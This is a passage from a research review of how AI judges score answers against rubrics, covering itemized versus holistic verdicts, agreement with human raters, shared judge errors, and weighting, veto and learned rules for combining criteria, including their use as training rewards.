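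The test has some limits. The whole-rubric runs came eight days after the others, and the companies may have updated their models in between. The rubrics were also short, averaging between two and ten criteria per text, so the result may not apply to a test like ClinConsensus, which has 30. Accuracy alone is also not enough to detect a halo effect. Researchers would have to check whether a judge's ratings on different criteria correlate more strongly than the human ratings do, and whether separate requests reduce the difference.

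Rating each criterion in a separate request took about five times as many requests, but cost only 1.8 times as much with the OpenAI and Google models and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek's. A developer who suspects a halo effect can therefore afford to try both methods on a sample that people have rated.

### Separate verdicts or one overall score

Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested the other change when they built Prosa. Their AI judges read the same full list of criteria in two conditions, so the amount of detail did not differ. In one, the judges answered yes or no to each criterion, and in the other they used the list as guidance for a single score from 1 to 10.

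Three AI judges ranked 16 models by overall scores and by separate verdicts on each criterion. With overall scores, the two judges that differed most put only seven models in the same position. With separate verdicts, they agreed on 14, and on all 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria. The figure of 14 is fairer because the researchers chose which criteria to remove using verdicts from the same judges on the same models.

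The contrast between 7 and 14 also exaggerates the difference. When the judges gave overall scores, their rankings still had an average correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.998 for separate verdicts, so many of the disagreements were between neighbouring models. One was about first place, where Google's judge put Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and the other two put GPT-5.2. With separate verdicts, all three put GPT-5.2 first, the model that had written the criteria. The study had no human ratings, so it is evidence that separate verdicts make AI judges agree more with each other, but it doesn't show whether the judges also agree more with experts.

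Chen and colleagues' survey summarizes two other results from 2026 that are less favourable to rubrics. In JudgmentBench, a test on legal tasks, rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the quality ranking, while comparisons between pairs of answers reached 0.91. As with comparative judgment of essays, the overall comparisons seem to have captured something that the criteria missed. But comparing two answers is a different task from scoring one, so the gap isn't due only to itemizing. In a study by Jayarao and colleagues, rubric guidance improved AI judges only marginally and took more than eight times as much computation. Models that reasoned before answering were about 10 percentage points more accurate than models that didn't.

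### Noticing what is missing

A judge that checks an answer piece by piece may overlook what the answer leaves out. Suppose a question about the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution could refer to either its passage or its ratification. The reference answer covers both, but the answer under review gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. A judge that checks each claim will find only one, confirm it, and perhaps declare the whole answer supported.

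Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured this problem with 200 ambiguous questions, each with several correct answers. For each question, the judge saw one complete answer and one that covered only the first half of the reference's points, and had to label each as supported, partially supported or unsupported. One version of the judge split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. Another split the reference into points and looked for each in the answer, and a third did both. The overall judge graded each answer as a whole, using a short rubric that named correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to being swayed by style. The table gives the share of correct labels.

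| What the judge splits up | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (overall verdict) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Both the answer and the reference | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer was the worst method for every model. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers this way. The comparison wasn't quite fair at first, because only the overall judge's instructions mentioned completeness. But the gap remained when Zhang added completeness to the claim-checking judge's instructions and ran them on a sample of 50 answers.

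Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that splitting an evaluation can make omissions harder to detect. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since splitting the reference beat the overall verdict by 12.5 to 21.3 points. Splitting the reference gave the judge a list of what the answer should contain, which splitting the answer cannot do. A HealthBench rubric is also such a list, so these results don't count against using one, but they do support basing the criteria on what a good answer contains rather than on what the answer being judged says.

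Checking the answer's own claims is more useful for catching falsehoods. When the bad answers stated common misconceptions, this check was at least as accurate as the overall verdict for all four models Zhang tried, and about three points better for two of them.

These labels came from cutting reference answers in half, not from experts. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled personally, the order reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 matched Zhang's labels on 54 answers when the answer was split, 52 when it gave an overall verdict and 50 when the reference was split. The reversal came from nine incomplete answers that Zhang accepted because everything in them was true. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether an omission counts as a fault before choosing what to split.

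### How well single verdicts match human ones

In a test of AI-written research reports, *Autorubric* compared two AI judges on 931 yes-or-no criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on about 28% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, and about 15% for criteria about depth or whether the report listed certain items. These figures measure agreement between two models rather than with experts. When an AI judge marked chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had already marked, it matched them on 78% of criteria, and on 81% after seeing five marked examples. An older model trained specifically for this exam reached 87%.

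High agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge has applied the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Google's model on long answers to everyday questions. It matched the human ratings 67% of the time, compared with 55% for one human rater against the others. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer would have matched 68%.

Agreement can be much lower on open-ended work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had 25 machine-learning experts compare research plans by two AI models for 100 research goals. Three leading models graded the plans using the same guidelines as the experts, and their majority verdict agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of 0.30. Goel and colleagues conclude that AI grading is noisy for a single plan but useful in aggregate.

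Experts and AI judges can also differ in how strictly they apply the same criterion, because splitting an evaluation into criteria doesn't settle how strict to be on each one. The experts in this study generally ticked a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, and they passed 74% of criteria for one model's plans and 80% for the other's. For most of their automated grading, Goel and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which the AI judge had to look for faults such as vagueness and could pass a criterion only if it found none. When Claude 4 Sonnet applied this rule to reference plans that another model had summarized from published papers, it passed 24% of criteria.

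Baumartz and colleagues report the most encouraging figures. They tested 15 openly available models on 631 German students' written responses in economics and medicine, and compared the models with human raters on 103 criteria, eight of which were total scores. On 91 of the 103 criteria, an AI model could replace a human rater without lowering agreement among the raters.

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. For each criterion, Baumartz and colleagues used the best of about 50 or more combinations of model and prompt, chosen after seeing the results. If 50 independent combinations each had a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 99% of the time. Real combinations overlap, so luck plays a smaller part, but a university that had to choose one combination in advance should expect to match its raters on fewer than 91 criteria. A human rater is also easy to replace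 when the humans barely agree with each other. In one economics task, the raters' agreement on whether a response reached a clear conclusion was only 0.04 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters.

### Reliable totals, unreliable criteria

On that same economics task, the raters' agreement on the total score was 0.65. Checking only the total would not have shown that they barely agreed on what counted as a clear conclusion.

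Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, found a similar gap in Korea. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 essays, six by school pupils and 24 by AI models, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in all. The total score, averaged over the three raters, had a reliability of 0.82, but reliability was about 0.4 for creative content and 0.23 for natural Korean phrasing.

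A total can be this reliable even if none of its parts are, because errors on different criteria partly cancel out. If all the criteria reflect one underlying quality and the errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula works for criteria just as it does for raters. Sixteen criteria with a reliability of 0.23 each would then give a total with a reliability of:

(16 × 0.23) / (1 + 15 × 0.23) = 0.83

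The Korean criteria did not all measure the same quality, which affected the comparison between pupils and AI. The AI essays scored 18 points higher on average. Correct spelling and a suitable register accounted for 45% of that gap, and every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The pupils averaged higher than any other group on creative content and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on those two criteria. So the total reliably favoured the AI essays, but largely because of qualities that are easy to score. The size of the gap may not hold elsewhere, because there were only six pupils' essays and the readers guessed at each essay's author while scoring it. The readers were human, but an AI judge's total can hide disagreement in the same way.

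### Errors that don't average out

Adding criteria cancels only the errors that are independent of each other, so a bias toward fluent answers that affects every criterion remains in the total. Suppose the error on each criterion has variance σ², and the errors on any two criteria correlate at ρ. Averaging k criteria leaves:

error variance of the average = σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) on one criterion is 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors are independent, averaging ten criteria reduces it to 0.06. If the errors correlate at 0.3, averaging ten criteria reduces it only to 0.12, and adding more criteria could not bring it below 0.11.

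Separate requests can lower ρ when the verdict on one criterion influences the next, but not when the judge responds to the text's fluency in every request. This may be one reason separate requests made so little difference to accuracy.

Different AI judges also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the AI judges agreed more with each other than with the human ratings on all seven sets of material with graded scales. For the learners' essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. The human raters put 36% of their essay ratings in the top two levels, while none of the three language models put more than about 4% there.

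Noisy human ratings could also make the judges seem to agree more with each other than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore examined mistakes by Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning. They took its 84 most confident wrong verdicts and checked how the language models had judged the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. The share was 97% when the models read whole rubrics, so how the criteria were presented made little difference here. However, some of these verdicts may not have been mistakes, because 62 of the 72 on material with several human raters concerned items on which the raters had disagreed.

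As with Kohli's panel, taking the median of four judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best one alone.

Comparing AI judges with each other can't reveal an error they all share, so developers need human ratings on each criterion. A small sample is enough to correct for uniform harshness, as with Sunkavalli's student essays. A bias toward fluent answers is harder to find, because the sample has to include fluent wrong answers and clumsy right ones. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the judges were harsh on essays partly because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. They propose repeating the test with sample essays for each level to see whether the judges lacked information that a better rubric could supply.

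## Once the criteria are fixed, does the way of combining them matter?

When an AI judge scores finished answers, reweighting the same verdicts usually changes accuracy by only a few percentage points. The combining rule matters more when the score is used to train a model, or when one serious fault should outweigh everything else.

### A formula or one overall score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025) contains the best-known test of aggregation by formula against aggregation by a model. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, an AI judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score was either a weighted sum of the judge's separate verdicts or a single overall score from the judge.

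The medical models then answered 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The science models took GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Score used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, criteria by o3-mini | 0.256 | 33.3% |
| One overall score, criteria by o3-mini | 0.311 | 38.6% |
| Weighted sum, criteria by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 30.3% |
| One overall score, criteria by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 36.6% |
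| One overall score, no criteria | 0.249 | 34.1% |
| One overall score, reference answer but no criteria | 0.316 | 37.8% |

The overall score beat the weighted sum in all four comparisons, though on GPQA the gaps are only about 11 and 13 questions. If the two methods were equally good, the overall score would come out ahead in all four by chance about one time in 16. Gunjal and colleagues evaluated each science model four times, and the results had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. That doesn't include the variation from retraining a model, which could be larger. On HealthBench, using criteria written by GPT-4o instead of o3-mini raised the weighted sum's result by 0.042, about twice the gap between the two ways of combining GPT-4o's criteria.

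Gunjal and colleagues conclude that letting the judge balance the criteria works better than using fixed, hand-chosen weights. But the two methods also differed in how the judge rated the answers. For the weighted sum, the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion separately, while for the overall score it read all the criteria together and could give partial credit.

The formula may also have given some criteria the wrong sign. About 13% of the medical criteria were "pitfalls", and the formula added 0.8 for each one an answer met. Gunjal and colleagues write that they phrased pitfalls so that a good answer would meet them. However, their instructions told the model writing the criteria to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one of their printed examples is that the answer does not mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. An answer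 meets that criterion by leaving out the risks. If criteria like this reached the formula unchanged, it rewarded the faults they described, whereas a judge reading the word "pitfall" would probably have understood that meeting them was bad.

The weights themselves seem to have made little difference, at least to the judge. In a separate experiment with overall scores, models scored 0.376 on HealthBench when trained without weights and 0.372 when trained with them.

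### A replication with repeated training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it trained each version three times. It used a newer small model, Qwen3-4B, and kept the wording of the medical criteria fixed while changing how the reward combined them. It then scored the trained models on two kinds of HealthBench criteria. Some were written for each conversation and resemble the training criteria. Others are shared across conversations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

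| Reward | Shared criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The overall score again beat the weighted sum, by 10.7 points on the shared criteria. Across the three training runs, the standard deviation was 2.2 points with the weighted sum and 0.1 with the overall score, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The result also held for a larger model and for training on dialogue. In science, neither the overall score nor the groups recovered more than 3.2 points. In medicine, every trained version did far worse on the shared criteria than the untrained model, so a better combining rule reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

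Grouping changes how much a model gains by improving on one criterion. Suppose three equally weighted criteria form a group, and the model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. If the criteria are scored separately and summed, raising the model's success on any of them by 10 percentage points adds 3.3% of the group's weight. If the group earns credit only when all three are met, and successes are independent, the same improvement adds only 1.8% on an easy criterion (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2) but 8.1% on the hard one (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). Training therefore pushes the model to improve on the criterion it usually misses.

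This experiment doesn't fully isolate the combining step either. The judge gave one verdict for each group, so a model combined the criteria within groups and a formula added up the verdicts. A cleaner test would give a model the finished verdicts and ask it only to combine them. Still, judging criteria together barely changed accuracy in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on existing answers, so more accurate ratings probably don't explain a 10-point gap. Training can magnify a small flaw in a reward because the model keeps learning to do whatever raises its score.

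### Different weights for the same verdicts

Two studies from October 2026 hold both the criteria and the verdicts fixed, and at first they seem to disagree. In *From Structure to Validity*, an AI system rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, and the formula used these ratings as weights. With two different AI judges, the resulting scores picked the answer that people preferred 73.2% and 73.0% of the time. Arranging the criteria in a tree lowered these figures to 72.6% and 71.3%. Giving less weight to overlapping criteria changed them to 72.2% and 73.3%. The researchers reasonably conclude that elaborate aggregation adds little.

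*Not All Criteria Matter* reports consistent gains from weighting criteria on six benchmarks. Its method prompts a model to pick the more important criterion in every pair, presenting each pair in both orders, and converts the answers into weights. The averages below are calculated from the results on those benchmarks.

| Weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| Numbers a model assigns in one step | 73.2% |
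| Labels such as "essential" and "optional" | 74.5% |
| Less weight for overlapping criteria | 74.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons of importance | 75.7% |

The studies are compatible because they use different baselines. *From Structure to Validity* found that refinements do not help once a formula uses importance weights, but it did not test equal weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* found that importance weights beat equal ones, and that simple labels produced more than half the gain. The advantage of pairwise comparisons over labels is less certain because the researchers chose two settings of their method separately for each benchmark. With other AI judges, the gain over equal weights ranged from 0.3 to 4.6 points.

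One of those settings is the ratio used to represent "more important". Suppose that, in the earlier chest pain rubric, the model ranks calling an ambulance above explaining the danger signs, and both above calm language. With a ratio of two, the method produces weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and the thorough answer that omits the ambulance beats the brusque one that includes it, 0.51 to 0.49. With a ratio of three, the brusque answer wins, 0.58 to 0.42. Average accuracy hardly changed for ratios of two or more, but the choice of ratio can still change an individual verdict.

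The equal-weights result from earlier research explains much of this pattern. In the earlier example with weights of 5, 3 and 1, the weighted and equal-weight totals correlated at 0.88, or at 0.96 with overlapping criteria. With bell-curve scores, two totals that correlate at ρ disagree about which of two random answers is better with this probability:

chance of disagreement = arccos(ρ) / π

The totals disagree on 16% of pairs when their correlation is 0.88 and on 9% when it is 0.96. If the importance weights are right in 60% of those disagreements, they raise accuracy by 3.2 or 1.8 percentage points, which is close to the gains in *Not All Criteria Matter*. So even when the totals are highly correlated, the weights can make a small but useful improvement in choosing between the two items in a pair.

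Ties probably contribute too. Equal weights on a handful of yes-or-no criteria often give two answers the same score, and a tie counts as half right. Unequal weights break most ties. If 10% of pairs are tied and the new weights rank 65% of those pairs correctly, accuracy rises by 1.5 points even if nothing else changes.

Weights should matter even less for ranking whole systems, because the differences average out over many tasks. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), three AI research agents kept the same order under four alternative weightings, and no agent's average moved by as much as 1.5 points. With only three agents, though, this isn't a demanding test.

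### Weighting by the judge's certainty

A formula can also give less weight to verdicts that the judge is unsure of. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, asked an AI judge about each criterion in six differently worded prompts. They took the majority verdict and set its weight by comparing the amount of disagreement with the judge's record on about 2,000 verdicts whose right answers they knew:

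weight = (1 + number of past verdicts with at least as much error) / (number of past verdicts + 1)

The error is the distance between the share of "yes" verdicts and the right answer, which is 1 or 0. A unanimous verdict always gets a weight of 1. If the judge says "yes" five times out of six, the distance from "yes" is 0.17. Suppose 300 of 2,000 past verdicts had an error at least that large. The weight is then 301/2,001, or 0.15, so one dissenting verdict greatly reduces a criterion's influence. (A last step rescales each answer's weights so that they add up to one.)

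Across five benchmarks and three AI judges, this method beat equal weights in every case, by 1.5 to 13.4 points (4.7 on average). Taking the majority verdict with equal weights improved results much less. These gains are compatible with the equal-weights result because the method mainly discounts unreliable ratings and can change the weights from one answer to the next. The method can't detect an error the judge makes confidently in all six wordings, such as a consistent preference for fluent text.

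The criteria can matter far more than any of these methods. On the RubricBench benchmark, replacing human-checked criteria with model-generated ones lowered equal-weight accuracy by 25 to 28 points, and certainty weights recovered only about one point. On another benchmark, the loss was 3 to 8 points.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

A criterion can have a large weight and still hardly affect the ranking. If nearly every answer gets the same rating on it, it can't separate good answers from bad ones. For uncorrelated criteria, each one's share of the variation in the total is:

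share = w²s² / Σw²s²

Here w is the weight and s is the standard deviation of the ratings. Researchers sometimes call this the effective weight. Suppose two equally weighted, uncorrelated criteria have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. Their variances are 0.01 and 0.16, so the second criterion contributes 16 times as much to the variance of the total as the first. The total correlates at 0.97 with the second criterion and 0.24 with the first.

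Ordinary yes-or-no criteria can produce these spreads. If a share p of answers meet a criterion, its spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.1 when 99% of answers meet it and 0.4 when 80% do. The 99% criterion might be "Recommends no dangerous dose", which explains little of the overall variation but matters a great deal for the 1% of answers that fail it. Standardizing both criteria would make failing the first lower the score four times as much as failing the second. That may be appropriate for a dangerous dose, but it would make no sense for a rare spelling mistake. An evaluator should therefore usually leave yes-or-no ratings unstandardized when the weights already express how bad each fault is.

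Graded ratings are different because how far apart they are may depend only on the scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a measure of text similarity on which an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. The paper's method spreads such scores out within each set of answers before combining them, so that the difference can affect the ranking.

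But Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equalizing the influence of every criterion can make rankings worse. Their AI judge scored answers on each criterion by how much more probable "yes" was than "no". They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains varied widely, averaging 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. When they used the correct verdicts to equalize the gains, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

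Dividing by a small gain magnifies noise. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20, another has a gain of 4, and the scores on both have random errors of about 4. After dividing by the gains, the errors are about 0.2 on the first and 1.0 on the second, so the second criterion, which the judge could hardly assess, now adds five times as much noise as the first. The original difference in gains had roughly weighted the criteria by reliability, much like the certainty weights of Pan and colleagues.

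Fan and colleagues raised the two figures to 77.2% and 16.1% by limiting extreme scores. Switching to a stronger judge instead raised them much more, to 84.9% and 37.0%. They also tried one dataset's official importance weights, which helped in four of ten settings and hurt in four. This is weak evidence against importance weights because the correct ranking in their tests depended only on how many criteria each answer met, which favours equal weights.

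### Sums, minimums and vetoes

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is a problem when an answer is excellent except for one dangerous error. Suppose three chatbots answer the question about chest pain, and an evaluator rates each answer from 0 to 1 on four equally weighted criteria. The first answer is fluent and complete but recommends a lethal dose of a painkiller. The second is curt but safe. The third is adequate throughout, although it suggests aspirin without asking about allergies.

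| | Fluent, lethal dose | Curt but safe | Adequate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tone | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Safe medication | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| **Lowest rating** | 0.0 | 0.3 | **0.6** |
| **Average, or 0 for dangerous medication** | 0.0 | **0.68** | 0.60 |

Each rule produces a different winner. Averaging selects the answer that could kill someone. The minimum rule avoids this but penalizes a brusque tone as heavily as a lethal dose, so it rejects the answer with the best medical advice. The veto works best here because it applies only to the fault serious enough to warrant it and lets scores on the other criteria offset each other.

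A large weight can act as a veto only if it exceeds the sum of all the other weights. In the original rubric for chest pain, the three weights add up to 9, so a new criterion about dangerous doses would need a weight above 9 to guarantee that every safe answer beats every dangerous one. HealthBench limits each penalty to 10 points, so if a rubric has 60 positive points, an otherwise perfect answer with one fatal error can still score 0.83.

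Evaluators can also combine an average with minimum scores. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) proposes rating AI's financial work from 0 to 5 on seven criteria. For high-stakes work, it requires a weighted average of at least 4 and no rating below 3. With equal weights, a report with six ratings of 5 and one of 1 averages 4.43, but it would still fail because one rating is below 3.

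Strict rules such as vetoes are more sensitive to rating errors than weighted sums are. Suppose an AI judge wrongly reports a fault 2% of the time and a rubric has ten vetoes. If the errors are independent, about 18% of faultless answers would get a zero (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In an equally weighted sum of ten criteria, the same errors would lower the average score of those answers by only 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. A rubric should therefore have few vetoes, and where the number of answers allows, a person should check each triggered veto before it takes effect.

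Strictness can also leave a training program with too little information. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a question's criteria into one group that earned credit only if every criterion was met, all the answers got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, so training couldn't tell which were better. The model still did as well on the shared criteria as with several groups (36.9 against 36.8) but slightly worse on the conversation-specific ones (33.5 against 35.0). In the version with several groups, each group also had a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care, that voided the group's credit. Removing these clauses lowered the score on the shared criteria by 2.3 points, a difference that could be chance with three training runs. Partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit.

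### Learning how people combine ratings

An organization can learn a rule from people's past verdicts instead of choosing one. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia developed a method for doing this at scientific conferences, where reviewers rate each paper on several criteria and also make an overall recommendation. Two reviewers may give a paper the same ratings but different recommendations because one cares more about novelty and the other about thorough experiments, so whether the paper is accepted depends partly on who reviews it.

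The method finds one function f that turns criterion ratings into a recommendation for everybody. A higher rating may never lower the recommendation, but f doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Among all such functions, it picks the one that minimizes:

total error = Σ |y − f(x)|

Here x is a reviewer's ratings, y is their recommendation, and the sum covers every review. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this is the only error measure in a broad family that meets three conditions: it follows the reviewers when they all agree, it respects the clear superiority of one paper over another, and no reviewer can gain by misreporting their opinion.

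The last condition is easiest to see when three reviewers give identical ratings but recommend 4, 5 and 9. Minimizing absolute error gives the median, 5, while minimizing squared error gives the mean, 6. If the reviewer who recommended 9 exaggerates and recommends 10, the mean rises but the median stays at 5.

*LLM-Rubric*, by Helia Hashemi and colleagues (2024), instead learns how individual people differ. An AI judge answers nine questions about a chatbot conversation, covering qualities such as naturalness and the quality of citations. The software records the probability the judge assigns to each possible answer, so an uncertain "3" differs from a confident one. A small neural network uses these probabilities to predict how a particular person would rate the conversation. Some of its parameters are shared by all raters and others are specific to one, so it can learn that one rater is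 harsh and another cares mostly about citations. On a four-point satisfaction scale, its typical error was below 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated judge. Chen and colleagues cite the work as evidence that ratings on several criteria can reliably approximate human judgments.

Learned weighting rules need data. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* recommends recording reviewers' real decisions to accept or reject AI-assisted work and fitting weights to those decisions. Its seven criteria would need roughly 105 to 140 decisions under Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per criterion. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) warns that AI judges' scores are often skewed and bunched together, which makes regression weights less trustworthy. The gains from learning weights can also be modest. A small network that Fan and colleagues trained to set weights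 beat equal weights in nine of ten settings, but mostly by less than two points.

The same approach can show how an AI judge combines criteria. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes fitting a separate set of weights to each of 19 AI judges, using each judge's assessments of 87 attributes to predict its overall verdicts. The fitted weights are a model of the judge, like the models Goldberg built of clinicians. A developer could use such a model to check whether a judge gives too much weight to polish before deciding whether to replace its overall score with a formula.

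A rule learned from overall verdicts also reproduces the mistakes in those verdicts, as the model of Einhorn's pathologists did. An organization that can observe later outcomes, such as whether a client had to correct an AI's report, should fit its weights to those outcomes instead.

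## Who should write the criteria, and what can go wrong?

People who know the task should usually have the final say over the criteria, because language models tend to miss unstated requirements in a request. The clearest evidence is a test in which the same AI judges used both human criteria and criteria they had written themselves.

### Human and model criteria with the same judge

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets that recorded which answer people preferred. For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into one, usually with four to six criteria. Each AI judge then chose between the answers under three conditions. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the answer that people preferred.

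| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The model judges did 22 to 28 points better with human criteria than with their own. They gained less than 7 points from writing their own criteria, except for DeepSeek's model. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria picked at random, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

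The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept hard pairs, including many in which the rejected answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why some judges did worse than chance without criteria. Pan and colleagues found a much smaller gap on another benchmark.

Many of the failures came from requests that nobody could fulfil as written. One user asked for code that would translate any database query from one language to another. The human criteria required the answer to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's criteria required a particular software library the user had never mentioned. Another user asked what 120,000 would earn over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's criteria checked the arithmetic and so favored an answer that assumed 3%. On safety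 questions, human criteria that stated when to refuse raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 25% to 91%.

Longer lists did not solve the problem. Five automated methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, since some may be sensible additions. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the lists missed something important.

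Even with human-set criteria, the judges chose the wrong answer in roughly 15% to 27% of pairs. In one case, the judge noted that an answer failed an essential criterion but still preferred it because it was better explained. A formula with a veto for essential criteria would have prevented that mistake.

### Where models can help

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite for research questions that need long answers. Rubrics from its automated method had a significantly higher win rate than human-written rubrics (28%) and rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge (40%). Such rubrics mostly list what an answer should cover, which a model may be able to gather more thoroughly than a busy expert. Guessing what a user meant but didn't say, a major difficulty in RubricBench, probably matters less here.

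Models also write better criteria when they have good source material. Goel and colleagues gave a model a published paper and had it write 15 criteria for a research plan with the same goal. A second model then cut the list to 10. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the criteria they checked. However, a high approval rate is little evidence that the list is complete.

To reduce omissions, some researchers have models break broad criteria into narrower ones. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, do this repeatedly and then filter out redundant or misaligned criteria. *From Structure to Validity* tested a similar idea by comparing a flat list with a tree of criteria. According to one AI judge, the flat list covered 52% of the experts' criteria and the tree covered 57%. According to another, they covered 42% and 44%.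 But repeated flat lists also averaged 57% according to the first judge, less than one point below the tree.

Human direction matters even more when a model designs the whole test. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a technical report from Meta, had an AI agent write tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria. When the agent chose the subject itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, leaving almost no room to distinguish stronger models. With a one-sentence human instruction for a test about whether authors had answered their reviewers' objections, the score fell to 83, and with a detailed specification and hand-picked sources, it fell to 66. Each test had only ten tasks, and it is unclear whether the specification or the sources helped more because they were added together.

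### Learning criteria from preferences

People can also supply criteria indirectly, by choosing between answers. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method, often called Auto-Rubric, that infers criteria from such choices:

1. A model reads two answers, knowing which one won, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. An AI judge applies the criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again.
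3. A program selects a small, varied set from all the criteria collected so far.
4. A model groups the selected criteria under five broad headings.

For the third step, the program turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then looks for the set with the highest coding rate:

coding rate = ½·log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²·m))

Here E contains the embeddings, m is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε sets how small a difference counts. Suppose ε² is 0.5 and each embedding has length 1. The determinant is 3 for one criterion. Adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 3, so the program gains nothing by including the same idea twice. Adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 4.

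The method needed only 70 pairs. With the resulting criteria, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the better answer 80.9% of the time on the RewardBench2 benchmark, about 6.5 percentage points more than without them. A model of the same size trained on 26 million preferences reached 78.2%.

The criteria were much less useful on RubricBench. Gemini 3 Flash reached 56.8% with Auto-Rubric, barely above its 56.4% with no criteria. General lessons from past choices probably don't help a judge notice that a particular request is impossible or lacks an interest rate. They can also carry over mistakes from those choices. If people tended to choose longer answers, a criterion that rewards length would pass the check in the second step.

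### Criteria that change during grading

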